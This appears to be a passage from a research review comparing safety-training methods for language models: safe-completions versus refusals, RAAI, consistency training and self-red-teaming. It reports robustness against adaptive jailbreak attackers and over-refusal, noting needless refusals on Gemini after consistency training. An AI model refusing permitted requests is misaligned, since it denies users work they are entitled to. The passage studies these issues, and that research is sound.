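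OpenAI trained two models that differed only in whether they learned refusals or safe-completions, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. Automated graders scored each model's answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers per prompt. In the first comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use requests, which could have a legitimate or harmful purpose. Safety on openly malicious requests stayed about the same, with a small decline for requests about illicit activity. GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models also differ in many ways besides this training.

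Among safe answers to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale in the matched pair. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score. Ratings from human reviewers, who judged answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy, are better evidence. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers and 87% of the refusal model's answers safe. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal model's in 30%.

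Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. Yuan and colleagues used fixed sets of prompts, so their results don't show how the models would fare against an attacker who adapts.

### Comparison with rejected-response training

RAAI needs only plain harmful requests and access to the model while it writes. Consistency training also needs working jailbreak prompts, and safe-completions need written policies and graders that can recognise a partly safe answer. Self-RedTeam and Active Attacks generate their own attacks but take far more computation than a single round of RAAI. A developer could apply their main idea by rerunning RAAI on the trained model and adding the new pairs, although the same inserted phrase would give less variety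 than a new attacker would.

Self-RedTeam and on-policy consistency training have the best evidence of protection against unseen attacks, because their tests included attackers that adjust to the target. Their results can't be ranked, since the models and attackers differ. RAAI's trained models have been tested only on plain requests.

Self-RedTeam also has the best record on over-refusal, and half of its prompts are harmless. RAAI's pairs include no harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues' consistency data had none either, and training on it led to many needless refusals on Gemini. Under OpenAI's safe-completions reward, a helpful answer that leaves out the dangerous part is a success, but a benchmark that counts only refusals could mark it as a failure.

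General ability is the hardest to compare. RAAI-trained models' scores on multiple-choice tests stayed flat, while Han and colleagues found losses after ordinary consistency training. But the tests Han and colleagues used included long mathematical problems and tasks with exact instructions, which nobody has tried on a RAAI-trained model. None of these groups tested RAAI's pairs, and only Irpan and colleagues compared training with and without rejected responses on the same refusals. OpenAI's control was a model trained to refuse, so its results don't show whether harmful rejected responses would add anything when the chosen response is a safe, partial answer.
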